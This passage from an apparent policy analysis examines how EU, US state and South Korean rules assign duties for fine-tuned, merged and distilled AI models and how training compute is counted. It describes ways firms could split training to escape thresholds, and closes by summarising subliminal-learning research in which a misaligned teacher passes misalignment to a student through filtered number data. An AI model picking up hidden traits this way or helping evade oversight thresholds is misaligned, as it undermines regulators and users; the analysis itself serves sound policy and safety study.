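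For a model like A, however, provider status would not do much for safety. Someone who uploaded an uncensored version would have to provide documents and copyright information but would not have to run safety tests, and could avoid most of the documents by qualifying for the open-source exemption. Whether the modifier counts as a provider matters much more when the base model is in the systemic-risk class, because a provider would then have to assess the altered model and reduce the risks.

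### Adding a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a second way to become a provider. Every modifier would carry out "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong because of the change. They take it from engineering methods that list possible failures and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. If the scan showed a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used.

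An increase in systemic risk would bring the full safety obligations, while other serious risks would bring only the documentation and copyright duties. Hacker and Holweg considered a stricter rule, under which every fine-tune would count as a substantial modification until thorough testing showed otherwise, but decided it would be too burdensome for smaller companies.

Their test can cover changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files might make someone a provider, though connecting it to an ordinary company archive would not. They would leave most faults from such changes to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems. In their example of the maintenance assistant with the outdated manual, the model itself works normally, and the tests for general-purpose models would probably miss the problem.

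The hospital supplier might well become a provider under this test. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a model that is fine-tuned on news reports and then falsely accuses a real person of a crime. They think scanning the data would have revealed the danger, because it contained personal information and accusations. Discharge letters are also full of personal information, and a model trained on them could invent details about real patients. If the supplier did become a provider, it would have to document its billion tokens of training data, but it would not have to test the assistant for drug interactions unless the risk counted as systemic.

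A scan would catch obvious dangers well, such as training on hate speech or deliberately removing refusals. It would be less reliable at catching emergent misalignment, because the training data can look harmless. Hacker and Holweg nevertheless cite emergent misalignment as a reason for scanning. Their test would be stronger if it also required modifiers to ask the modified model a small standard set of questions on unrelated subjects. Honest modifiers might disagree about what counts as a major risk, and those who publish uncensored models under pseudonyms would probably not do a scan at all.

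### One test for safety and liability

Hacker and Holweg also want to apply their test to decide who becomes a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, which relies on product safety rules to define a substantial modification. They argue that for AI, those rules are in the AI Act, because it is more specific than the EU's general law on consumer products. Otherwise, the definition could change depending on whether a company had built the AI into a consumer product. A single test would also be simpler for companies, since a modifier who became a provider would know that it was also a manufacturer.

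This makes sense if the test includes risk, as theirs does, but it would work badly with the Commission's threshold alone. If only providers counted as manufacturers, someone who sold a dangerous fine-tune could argue that they had used too little compute to be liable for the modification. The Commission's guidelines also state that they do not apply to other EU laws, "including on liability", so a court would have little reason to use the one-third figure. Hacker and Holweg rely on the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23), which concerns high-risk systems and would apply to a model like A only by analogy.

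The Commission wanted a criterion that many companies could check easily, and it regards compute as imperfect but the most suitable measure at present. It argues that the high threshold and the limited duties above it let the vast majority of developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". A company that fine-tunes A on a billion tokens can work out in a few minutes whether it exceeds the threshold, whereas a scan of consequences would take longer and could lead to arguments with the regulator.

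But the certainty is incomplete, because the guidelines are not binding, the threshold is only indicative, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Companies whose modifications fall between the fallback threshold and the real one may not know which applies to them. The argument about burden is stronger, especially for the many modified models that hardly anyone downloads.

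### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order its provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving false or incomplete answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this extension does not cover Composer 2, which Cursor released in 2026.

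The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 providers. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties.

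Cornelißen adds that the requests went mainly to companies that were not in informal contact with the AI Office. A modifier as large as Cursor could be one of them, but the published reports do not name any modifier as a recipient. Since then, much of the public attention has been on the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

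The AI Office also accepts complaints from companies that build on general-purpose models. The hospital supplier could complain if A's developer failed to provide information it owed. A patient or competitor who suspected a modifier had crossed the one-third threshold would have more difficulty, because they would need to know how much compute the modifier had used.

Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as compute, which would also help with modifiers. The public knows Cursor's share of the compute only because the company released a figure. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the AI Office request information from providers. A less open modifier could reply that it is not a provider, and the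 AI Office would need the modifier's compute figures to prove otherwise.

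## How is compute counted when a model starts from someone else's weights?

A modifier that must report its compute to the AI Office can easily count what it used for its own training. But another company trained the weights it started from, often with far more compute, and lawmakers have not agreed on how to treat that compute.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the usual reasons for using compute thresholds. Compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. A high threshold also spares smaller companies. Developers plan their compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. EU law relies on this early planning and requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, even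 if training is still under way.

Several of these thresholds apply to cumulative compute, because developers train models in stages and could otherwise treat each stage as a separate, smaller project. The total is simple to calculate when one company does all the training. But when one company pretrains a base model and another fine-tunes it, neither has used all the compute that went into the finished model. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether the base model's compute counts towards the new model's total, and whether that total makes the modifier responsible.

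### The EU's two definitions of training compute

Paragraph 118 of the annex to the European Commission's guidelines defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, it is "the total amount of compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a systemic-risk model, and for deciding whether a model is one, it is "the cumulative amount of compute used to train the model". The cumulative figure is broader and includes, for example, the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if the developer later discards that data.

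The difference could affect whether a modification reaches the one-third threshold. Reinforcement learning may use a lot of compute to generate attempts, and it is debatable whether this compute contributes "directly" to updating the weights. Someone modifying A, which is not in the systemic-risk class, might leave it out and report much less compute than a company that did the same training on a systemic-risk model.

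Under paragraph 121, a developer that merges models or starts from existing weights must include in its cumulative total "the training compute used to train the combined model weights". There is no exception for open weights, although the Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data and to train a teacher model in distillation. The hospital supplier's assistant therefore has a cumulative total of about 6.3004 × 10^24 FLOP, of which the supplier contributed only a very small fraction.

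Compute is harder to count when models are merged. Suppose two companies each fine-tune A using 10% of its original compute, and a hobbyist averages the two results. Each parent model has a total of 6.93 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding those totals gives 1.39 × 10^25, which would put the merged model in the systemic-risk class, but it counts A's original training twice. Counting A once gives 7.56 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The annex does not cover shared ancestors, but counting A once is more sensible because its developer trained it only once.

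The one-third threshold compares only the modifier's own compute with the original model's, so inheriting a large total does not make anyone a provider. Inherited compute matters afterwards, when a modifier who has become a provider needs to know whether its model is in the systemic-risk class. Averaging weights takes almost no compute, so the hobbyist would be far below the threshold however the Commission counted A.

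### California and Illinois

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have judged modifiers by the compute and cost of their own training. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces its two thresholds. A model was "covered" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A model "created by fine-tuning a covered model" was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A modifier who reached the second threshold became a developer with its own duties. If the fine-tuning fell below it, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that it did not cause or enable catastrophic harm.

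Under this scheme, somebody would still have been responsible after a series of small modifications, but the developer of an open-weight model would have had duties concerning derivatives it might never see. The bill also appears to have had a drafting mistake. Read literally, its definition of a derivative included a fine-tune below 3 × 10^25 operations only if it cost more than $10 million. The definition could therefore have excluded a cheaper fine-tune that removed a model's refusals, even though it covered unmodified copies.

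An earlier draft of SB 1047 seems to have set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's compute. thezvi's commentary *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes a clause requiring developers to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had reached it. In practice, this meant disclosing the original compute "so we can divide by four". Someone who modifies an open model in the EU often has no equivalent right, because of the open-source exemption.

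California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has no separate threshold for derivative models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition doesn't require the same developer to have trained the preceding model, so compute from another developer's model seems to count.

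SB 53 places its duties on a "frontier developer", defined by the compute a person "has used, or intends to use", so a company has to use more than 10^26 operations itself to qualify. If it adds a small amount of compute to another company's model and the total passes 10^26, it may have made a frontier model for which no one is the frontier developer.

California could correct this. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Counting inherited compute toward a modifier's total would make both harder whenever the upstream developer had kept its figures secret.

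Illinois followed with a law signed on 6 July 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model in nearly the same way as California's law. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in that definition, but omits California's words about what the person "has used".

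A regulator in Illinois could therefore argue that the original training run also counts toward a modifier's compute. The legislature probably didn't intend this. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions "materially identical" to those in California and New York. A legislature would also be unlikely to make a change as big as holding companies responsible for each other's training just by leaving out a few words.

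### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes as systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the system must also be state of the art and capable of widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

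The duties belong to the developer that trained the system, but a downstream company can become responsible by substantially modifying it. Eichen's examples from the government's guidelines include retraining at least a third of the parameters, changing the architecture, and fine-tuning that alters the system's scope or risk profile.

Testing whether a third of the parameters have changed is very different from testing whether the modification used a third of the compute. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the hospital supplier's billion tokens would be enough to meet the parameter test if A were a high-performance system. A low-rank adapter in a separate file changes none of A's own parameters, though it might alter the model's behaviour as much. The test of whether the risk profile has changed is better because it would cover the removal of refusals by either method.

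The word "cumulative" suggests that South Korea counts a base model's compute. According to BKL, a Korean law firm, the guidelines specify what goes into the total and when to assess it. For a modifier, the amount of compute matters less than what the modification did. The rules are still changing. In August 2026, the software industry association BSA asked the ministry to postpone a draft notice on how companies should carry out the safety duties, because the government was still revising the Act (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026). The government has approved a revised enforcement decree to go with a partial amendment, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act*.

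The table applies each rule to the same case. One company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another adds 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

| Rule | Does the first company's compute count towards the new model? | Does the second company take on a developer's or provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Yes | Normally not, because it used only 22% of the original compute |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unclear | Only if the first company's compute counts, because the fine-tuning threshold applies only to base models that are already covered |
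| SB 53 | Apparently yes | No, because its own training is below 10^26 |
| Illinois | Apparently yes | Probably not |
| South Korea | Probably | Only if the modification is substantial and the system meets the other two conditions |

### The argument for leaving open models out

Casper and colleagues want a developer to count all the compute it uses itself, buys or obtains through partners. They would exempt the compute used to make existing resources that anyone can get for free, including open-weight models. One reason is that records of how these resources were made are often inconsistent. They also argue that open models already provide a "zero-effort capability floor". Anyone can already use an open model, so a regulator gains little by counting its compute toward the total of each company that downloads it.

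The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by large AI companies, had recommended the same exemption in a 2024 brief. Casper and colleagues support the exemption but criticise other parts of the brief for letting developers leave out too much of their work.

Exempting open models creates a loophole. A developer could publish a half-finished model, download its own weights and start counting compute again from zero. Casper and colleagues would therefore still count a resource that the same developer had released recently, for example in the six months before work on the new model began. A developer could get around this by waiting seven months, but that would put it at a disadvantage because its competitors could use the weights in the meantime.

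The exemption is harder to apply to a model that is both free and part of a business deal. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, so its weights look like an exempt open resource. But Moonshot said that Cursor used it under a commercial partnership, and compute obtained through a partnership is supposed to count. The answer makes little difference for Composer 2.5, because adding Kimi's 15% share of the total would raise Cursor's own figure by less than a fifth. The hospital supplier's figure would rise about 15,000-fold if its base model's compute counted.

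### The argument for counting everything

The capability floor is a good reason not to worry much about another copy of A, but a weaker reason to ignore A's compute when someone builds a more capable model on top of it. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to A. A regulator that left out A's compute would treat the result like a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the new model starts with nearly everything A learned. If compute is supposed to indicate what a model can do, the total including A's compute is the better figure. The European Commission's general rule is likewise to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

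Casper and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that modest further training can substantially change a very capable model, and that regulators may want a special rule for developers who start from an open model that has already passed a threshold. They cite SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold as an example but do not recommend a particular rule.

Counting all the compute can be unfair to whoever trains the model last. If A's developer had stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the next company could push the model past 10^25 by adding little more than 1% to the total. It would then have to assess a model that was almost entirely someone else's work. This might happen quite often, because a developer that wants to avoid the systemic-risk rules has a reason to stop just below the threshold.

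A reasonable compromise would be to count inherited compute when classifying the model, but to hold a modifier responsible only if it contributed a meaningful share of the compute. The EU's rules roughly do this. But several companies could together take a model past the compute threshold without any of them contributing enough to be responsible.

### A chain that passes the EU threshold

Suppose company B takes A and trains it further, using 30% of A's compute. Company C then takes B's model and adds 30% of the new total:

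- A: 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- A and B: 6.3 × 10^24 × 1.3 ≈ 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- A, B and C: 6.3 × 10^24 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP

With full fine-tuning, B trained the model on 4.5 trillion tokens and C on nearly 5.9 trillion. These are large projects, but each company used less than a third of the compute used to train the model it started from, so neither would normally become a provider. A's developer is not responsible for the result either, because neither company did the training on its behalf. The AI Act presumes that C's model belongs in the systemic-risk class, yet nobody clearly has the duty to assess it.

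Longer chains can start from smaller models. If each of n modifiers adds just under a third, they can reach the threshold from a base model of about

10^25 × (3/4)^n FLOP

This is 7.5 × 10^24 for one modifier, 5.6 × 10^24 for two and 4.2 × 10^24 for three.

A clause in the European Commission's draft of April 2025 added the modifier's compute to the compute used for the original model. It would have made C responsible if C could be expected to know how much compute went into B's model. The Commission reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, since its developer had no duty to. The modifier would therefore have had to assess the whole model, not only its own changes.

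The final guidelines have no such clause. Section 3.2, on modifiers, now covers systemic risk only where the original model was already classed as a systemic-risk model.

The Commission could still try to hold C responsible by arguing that C changed the model significantly, which is the underlying test. C would reply that its training had no special effect when the total passed 10^25, and that the Commission does not normally treat a 30% addition as significant.

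The Commission would have a better argument that A's model is the "original", since B never became a provider and A's was the last model in the chain that had one. C's training used 39% as much compute as A's, which is above the threshold. This reading makes some sense because A's model is also the last one that anyone had to document. But C could be caught by surprise if B had not disclosed how much training it added, and some chains would still escape the rule. If B and C had each added 30% of A's original compute, both would have stayed below the threshold even though the total would have reached 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP.

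The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that class. Designation would confirm the status of C's model, but the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, so the Commission would still have to show that C was a provider. It would also have to find out about the model, which nobody was clearly obliged to report.

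Even if C counted as a provider, it might avoid the systemic-risk duties. A provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts that this standard will rise over time. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. With a model 6% above that threshold, C would have a fairly good case in 2026, when the leading developers use far more compute. But it would have to prove its case and comply with the duties until the Commission agreed.

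The missing clause probably lets few very dangerous models through now. Restoring it would still be worthwhile, with a minimum compute contribution to protect companies that add only 1%. That would be much clearer than stretching the "significant change" test to cover these models.

### Splitting a project between companies

Other companies could deliberately use the same arithmetic to avoid the rules, although B and C did not intend to. A developer planning a model above 10^25 FLOP might divide the training among several firms, so that each appears to be making a modest modification.

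The EU guidelines cover the more obvious cases where several organisations share the training. If a provider hires another firm to continue the training, the compute that firm uses counts towards the total for the provider's own model. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. Firms that conceal their agreement, or don't need one, are harder to deal with. For example, a company could publish a partly trained model, expecting a friendly firm to finish it.

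SB 1047 and the Illinois law both define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A regulator could use this definition to add together the compute of firms that had coordinated, even without a written contract. Casper and colleagues also treat formal partners as a single developer, but their definition would not cover firms that have only an informal understanding.

SB 53 is weaker here because it doesn't mention affiliates when it defines who has used enough compute, although it does add up their revenue to decide which developers count as large. A corporate group might try to stay under the compute threshold by splitting a training run between two subsidiaries. The state could argue that the parent company trained the model through them, but its case would be easier if the law expressly combined their compute.

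If companies split a project openly by publishing the intermediate weights, every competitor gets them too, so they would probably prefer to transfer the weights privately. Private transfers tend to leave contracts, payments and messages, which investigators could use to show that the companies were working together.

### An error margin as large as a modification

Any rule that adds up compute depends on companies' estimates, and the final EU guidelines allow a margin of 30% of the reported figure. The April draft was much tighter in one respect, since it presumed an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5%. A wide margin helps with inherited compute, because a modifier may have to estimate the original model's compute from little more than its size and a rough count of its training tokens.

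However, the 30% margin is as large as C's entire modification. If the reported total for B's model was 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be 1.06 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The model might therefore have passed the systemic-risk threshold before C modified it.

The one-third threshold is even more sensitive, because it divides one estimate by another. Suppose a modifier reports that it used 30% of the original compute, and both of its figures are within the margin. If the errors go in opposite directions, the true share could be as low as

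0.30 × 0.7 / 1.3 ≈ 16%

or as high as

0.30 × 1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 56%

A rule based on the sum of the compute estimates, like the draft's, would be less affected by poor information than one based on a ratio. If every estimate in a chain is wrong by at most 30%, the total is also wrong by at most 30%, and some of the errors are likely to cancel out.

Providers have to use their best judgement, rather than pick the most convenient number within the margin, and document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Casper and colleagues would require a more detailed, itemised report that gives the calculation for each stage of development and explains any reliance on open resources. If B and C both had to file such reports, a regulator could trace the chain back to A and estimate the total compute, even under a law that did not count A's compute towards either company's total.

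## How is compute counted when a model is distilled from another?

A company can build on another company's model without having its weights, by training a "student" model on the outputs of the "teacher" model. The student may start from random weights or from a different existing model. It contains none of the teacher's weights, so a regulator who traced its weights back through every earlier model would not find the teacher.

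### How distillation works

A developer starts with a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and has the teacher answer each one, often several times. The developer then discards the answers that fail a check. A program can check whether a number is right or whether code runs, and another model can grade answers that have no single correct form. The developer trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as it would with human-written text.

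Another version uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a sentence begins "For the headache, take", and the teacher gives "aspirin" a probability of 60% and "ibuprofen" 30%. The finished text shows only the word that the teacher picked, but the probabilities also show the student that ibuprofen was a reasonable choice. Training minimises

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A developer needs the teacher's weights, or a service that reveals the probabilities, so people mostly use this method with their own models or open-weight ones. Google trained its Gemma 3 models this way.

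A teacher model can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student then learns from those grades without training on any of the teacher's text.

Most rules about modified models do not fit a student, meaning a model trained on another model's outputs. The EU's one-third threshold, for example, compares a modifier's compute with the original model's, but a student trained from scratch has no original. If a student starts from existing weights, the original is the model those weights came from. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, made 10,750 bilingual examples from them, and used the examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Under the EU test, Qwen would be the original and o1 would be irrelevant, although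 the researchers wanted o1's abilities.

Anyone who trains a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is its provider, so the student will usually have one. It is less certain whether the student belongs in the systemic-risk class, where safety testing is compulsory, because that depends on how much of the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total.

### What the EU counts

Under paragraph 120 of the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that privately generates 100 answers and keeps ten for training must count the compute used to generate all 100. Paragraph 122 excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data (data that a model generated) and the compute used to train the teacher (the model being distilled).

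Some legal summaries say that a distilled model's compute includes its teacher's. The law firm DLA Piper, for example, writes that "distillations or quantized versions" of a model must take into account the compute used to create the original. This is right for a quantized model, which inherits the original's weights, but wrong for a distilled one. The Commission's April 2025 draft, which Casper and colleagues describe as supporting the inclusion of the teacher's compute, may have caused some of the confusion.

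The exclusion makes a large difference. Suppose a teacher has 400 billion parameters, its student has 30 billion, and each is pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 100 billion tokens of answers for the student. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, instead of the 6 needed for training, because the weights do not change.

- Training the teacher: 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
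- Generating the answers: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 8 × 10^22 FLOP
- Pretraining the student: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- Training the student on the answers: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Counting the teacher's training compute raises the student's total from about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold, to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

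Counting discarded answers changes little. If the developer kept only one answer in ten, generating all the answers would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the student's total would rise to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher would have to generate about 9 trillion tokens, most of them discarded, to bring the student's total above 10^25 FLOP.

The result is quite different if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining. The teacher then has to process all 15 trillion tokens:

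2 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The guidelines do not discuss this method. But their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and paragraph 122 exempts only the compute used to train the teacher, not the compute used to run it for the student. On that reading, the student's total is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A developer could stay below the threshold by training the same student on a smaller set of written answers.

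A developer might also never release the teacher. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that its 400-billion-parameter teacher was only a development tool, and sell a student whose compute is counted as 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model, but only if it noticed that the student's capabilities justified doing so.

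### The distillation loophole

Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole" and would close it by counting the teacher's training as part of the student's development. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek partly distilled from its reasoning model R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of R1.

They would exempt teacher models that anyone can get for free, for the same reasons they would exempt other open resources. Their position on a closed teacher owned by another company is less clear. They want developers to count what they buy and to estimate the compute behind a closed service, for example from market prices. That estimate could cover only the compute used to answer the developer's prompts, or also a share of the compute used to train the teacher.

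In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) adds the teacher's training compute to the student's when counting compute for a distilled model. He wants governments to cap training compute at a level such as 10^27 FLOP, and developers could easily evade a cap if they were allowed to leave out the teacher's compute. His method traces a "compute causal graph", which contains every earlier computation that could have changed the result. If an input came from another model, the count includes that model's training, then the training of any model that supplied its inputs, and so on. The tracing stops where a person has significantly changed an input.

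This table applies the different methods to the imaginary student.

| Method of counting | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, private answers | 2.8 × 10^24 | No |
| EU, answers published | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| EU, teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining | 1.5 × 10^25, if the teacher's processing counts | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues, developer's own closed teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 | Yes |
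| Casper and colleagues, another company's open teacher | 2.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Aguirre | 3.9 × 10^25 | Yes |

Including the teacher's compute in the student's total can lead to double counting. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pretrained weights and then used R1's outputs to finish training V3, so adding the two models' totals would count V3's pretraining twice. A regulator can correct this if it knows how the models were trained from one another. It is harder to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count. Counting all 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would make little sense for a student trained on one email written by the teacher, and there is no obvious formula for a student trained on 100 billion tokens of the teacher's output.

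The figures are also often unavailable, and a company that has distilled a competitor's model against its wishes is unlikely to say so. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on the outputs of its Claude models. If any of those outputs went into Kimi K2.5, Cursor's Composer would also be derived in part from Claude, and Aguirre's count would require Cursor to include a compute figure that only Anthropic knows.

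Ordinary web text poses the most awkward problem because it now contains a lot of chatbot writing. Under a recursive count, an unedited chatbot answer on a forum would add all of that chatbot's training compute to the total of every model trained on the page. Before long, nearly every new model's total would include the compute of the same few famous models, and the totals would no longer separate powerful models from weak ones. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. A developer could therefore publish its synthetic data and stop counting it, but in the example this would cut the total by only 3% and give competitors the data.

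A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It would count the teacher's training compute only when the student's developer, or a formal partner, trained the teacher and used it systematically. The developer would then have the figures, and the web text would not affect the count. The Commission could adopt this rule by amending one line of paragraph 122. The rule would not cover students distilled from other companies' closed models, so a regulator would have to rely on testing those students.

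### New York's deleted clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. This approach was simpler because it did not require adding the teacher's compute to the student's.

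The imaginary student would not have been covered, because its teacher was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. With a teacher above that level, the student would have been close to the act's cost threshold. By the Commission's figures, an Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second and achieves about half of that in practice. At that rate, the student's 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.6 million at $3 an hour or $5.3 million at $3.50. The act counted only the final training run, so the cost of generating the teacher's answers was excluded.

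The definition of distillation also had gaps. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model (the teacher) to train a smaller one (the student) with similar capabilities. It probably excluded reinforcement learning in which the teacher only graded the student's attempts, as well as cases where the student was as large as the teacher. Outsiders often don't know how large a closed teacher is. A model distilled from a distilled model did not count either, because the teacher had to qualify by its own compute and cost.

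The clause would also have missed most of the companies now accused of unauthorised distillation. The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that had trained only one student model, for $6 million, would have fallen far below that threshold. In practice, the clause would mainly have stopped large American companies from releasing small versions of their own models without safety protocols.

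New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new version drops the $100 million test and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows California's, which adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run. Distillation does not modify an earlier model, so only the student's own training compute counts.

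The replacement's list of what a developer's safety framework must cover also leaves out a duty from the original act. That act required large developers to describe how they would test whether others could use their model "to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. This would have made the developer of a teacher model think about distillation before release.

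### What students learn

Distillation can transfer a lot of ability with very little compute. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek described fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored only 47%.

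R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, generating the ones DeepSeek kept would have taken about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than the hospital supplier used to fine-tune base model A. The *s1* experiment needed even less. It also used distillation, because a Google Gemini model wrote the reasoning in its 1,000 examples. So the EU's count of generation compute is a poor measure of what a student model has gained, even when it includes every discarded answer.

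These results concern mathematics, where a program can easily filter out wrong answers. Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities and is better at preserving selected skills in smaller systems. In one of its examples from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to help a smaller model learn to coordinate AI agents on programming problems. The university's earlier team, which trained Qwen on o1's answers, warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would have to wait for other people's breakthroughs.

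Safeguards do not transfer as reliably. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep them. The post gives no test results for such models, but the argument is plausible, since a developer that wants useful answers will filter refusals out of the training data. However, if the teacher model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the student is not trained on that explanation. The danger comes more from the student's general skill, which its developer or a later user can use for harm.

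### Traits hidden in the data

A student can also acquire traits that nobody can see in its training data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed everything except the numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

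The team repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of the team's mathematical argument shows why a shared starting point matters. Let w be the weights that both models start from, and let w + d be the teacher's weights after a small change d, such as the one that produces a love of owls. On any given prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step towards the teacher's output, using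 squared error, changes the student's weights by

s = η JᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this change by the teacher's gives

d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's weights never move in the opposite direction from the teacher's, whatever the prompt is about. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher's animal preferences. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and this result would not hold.

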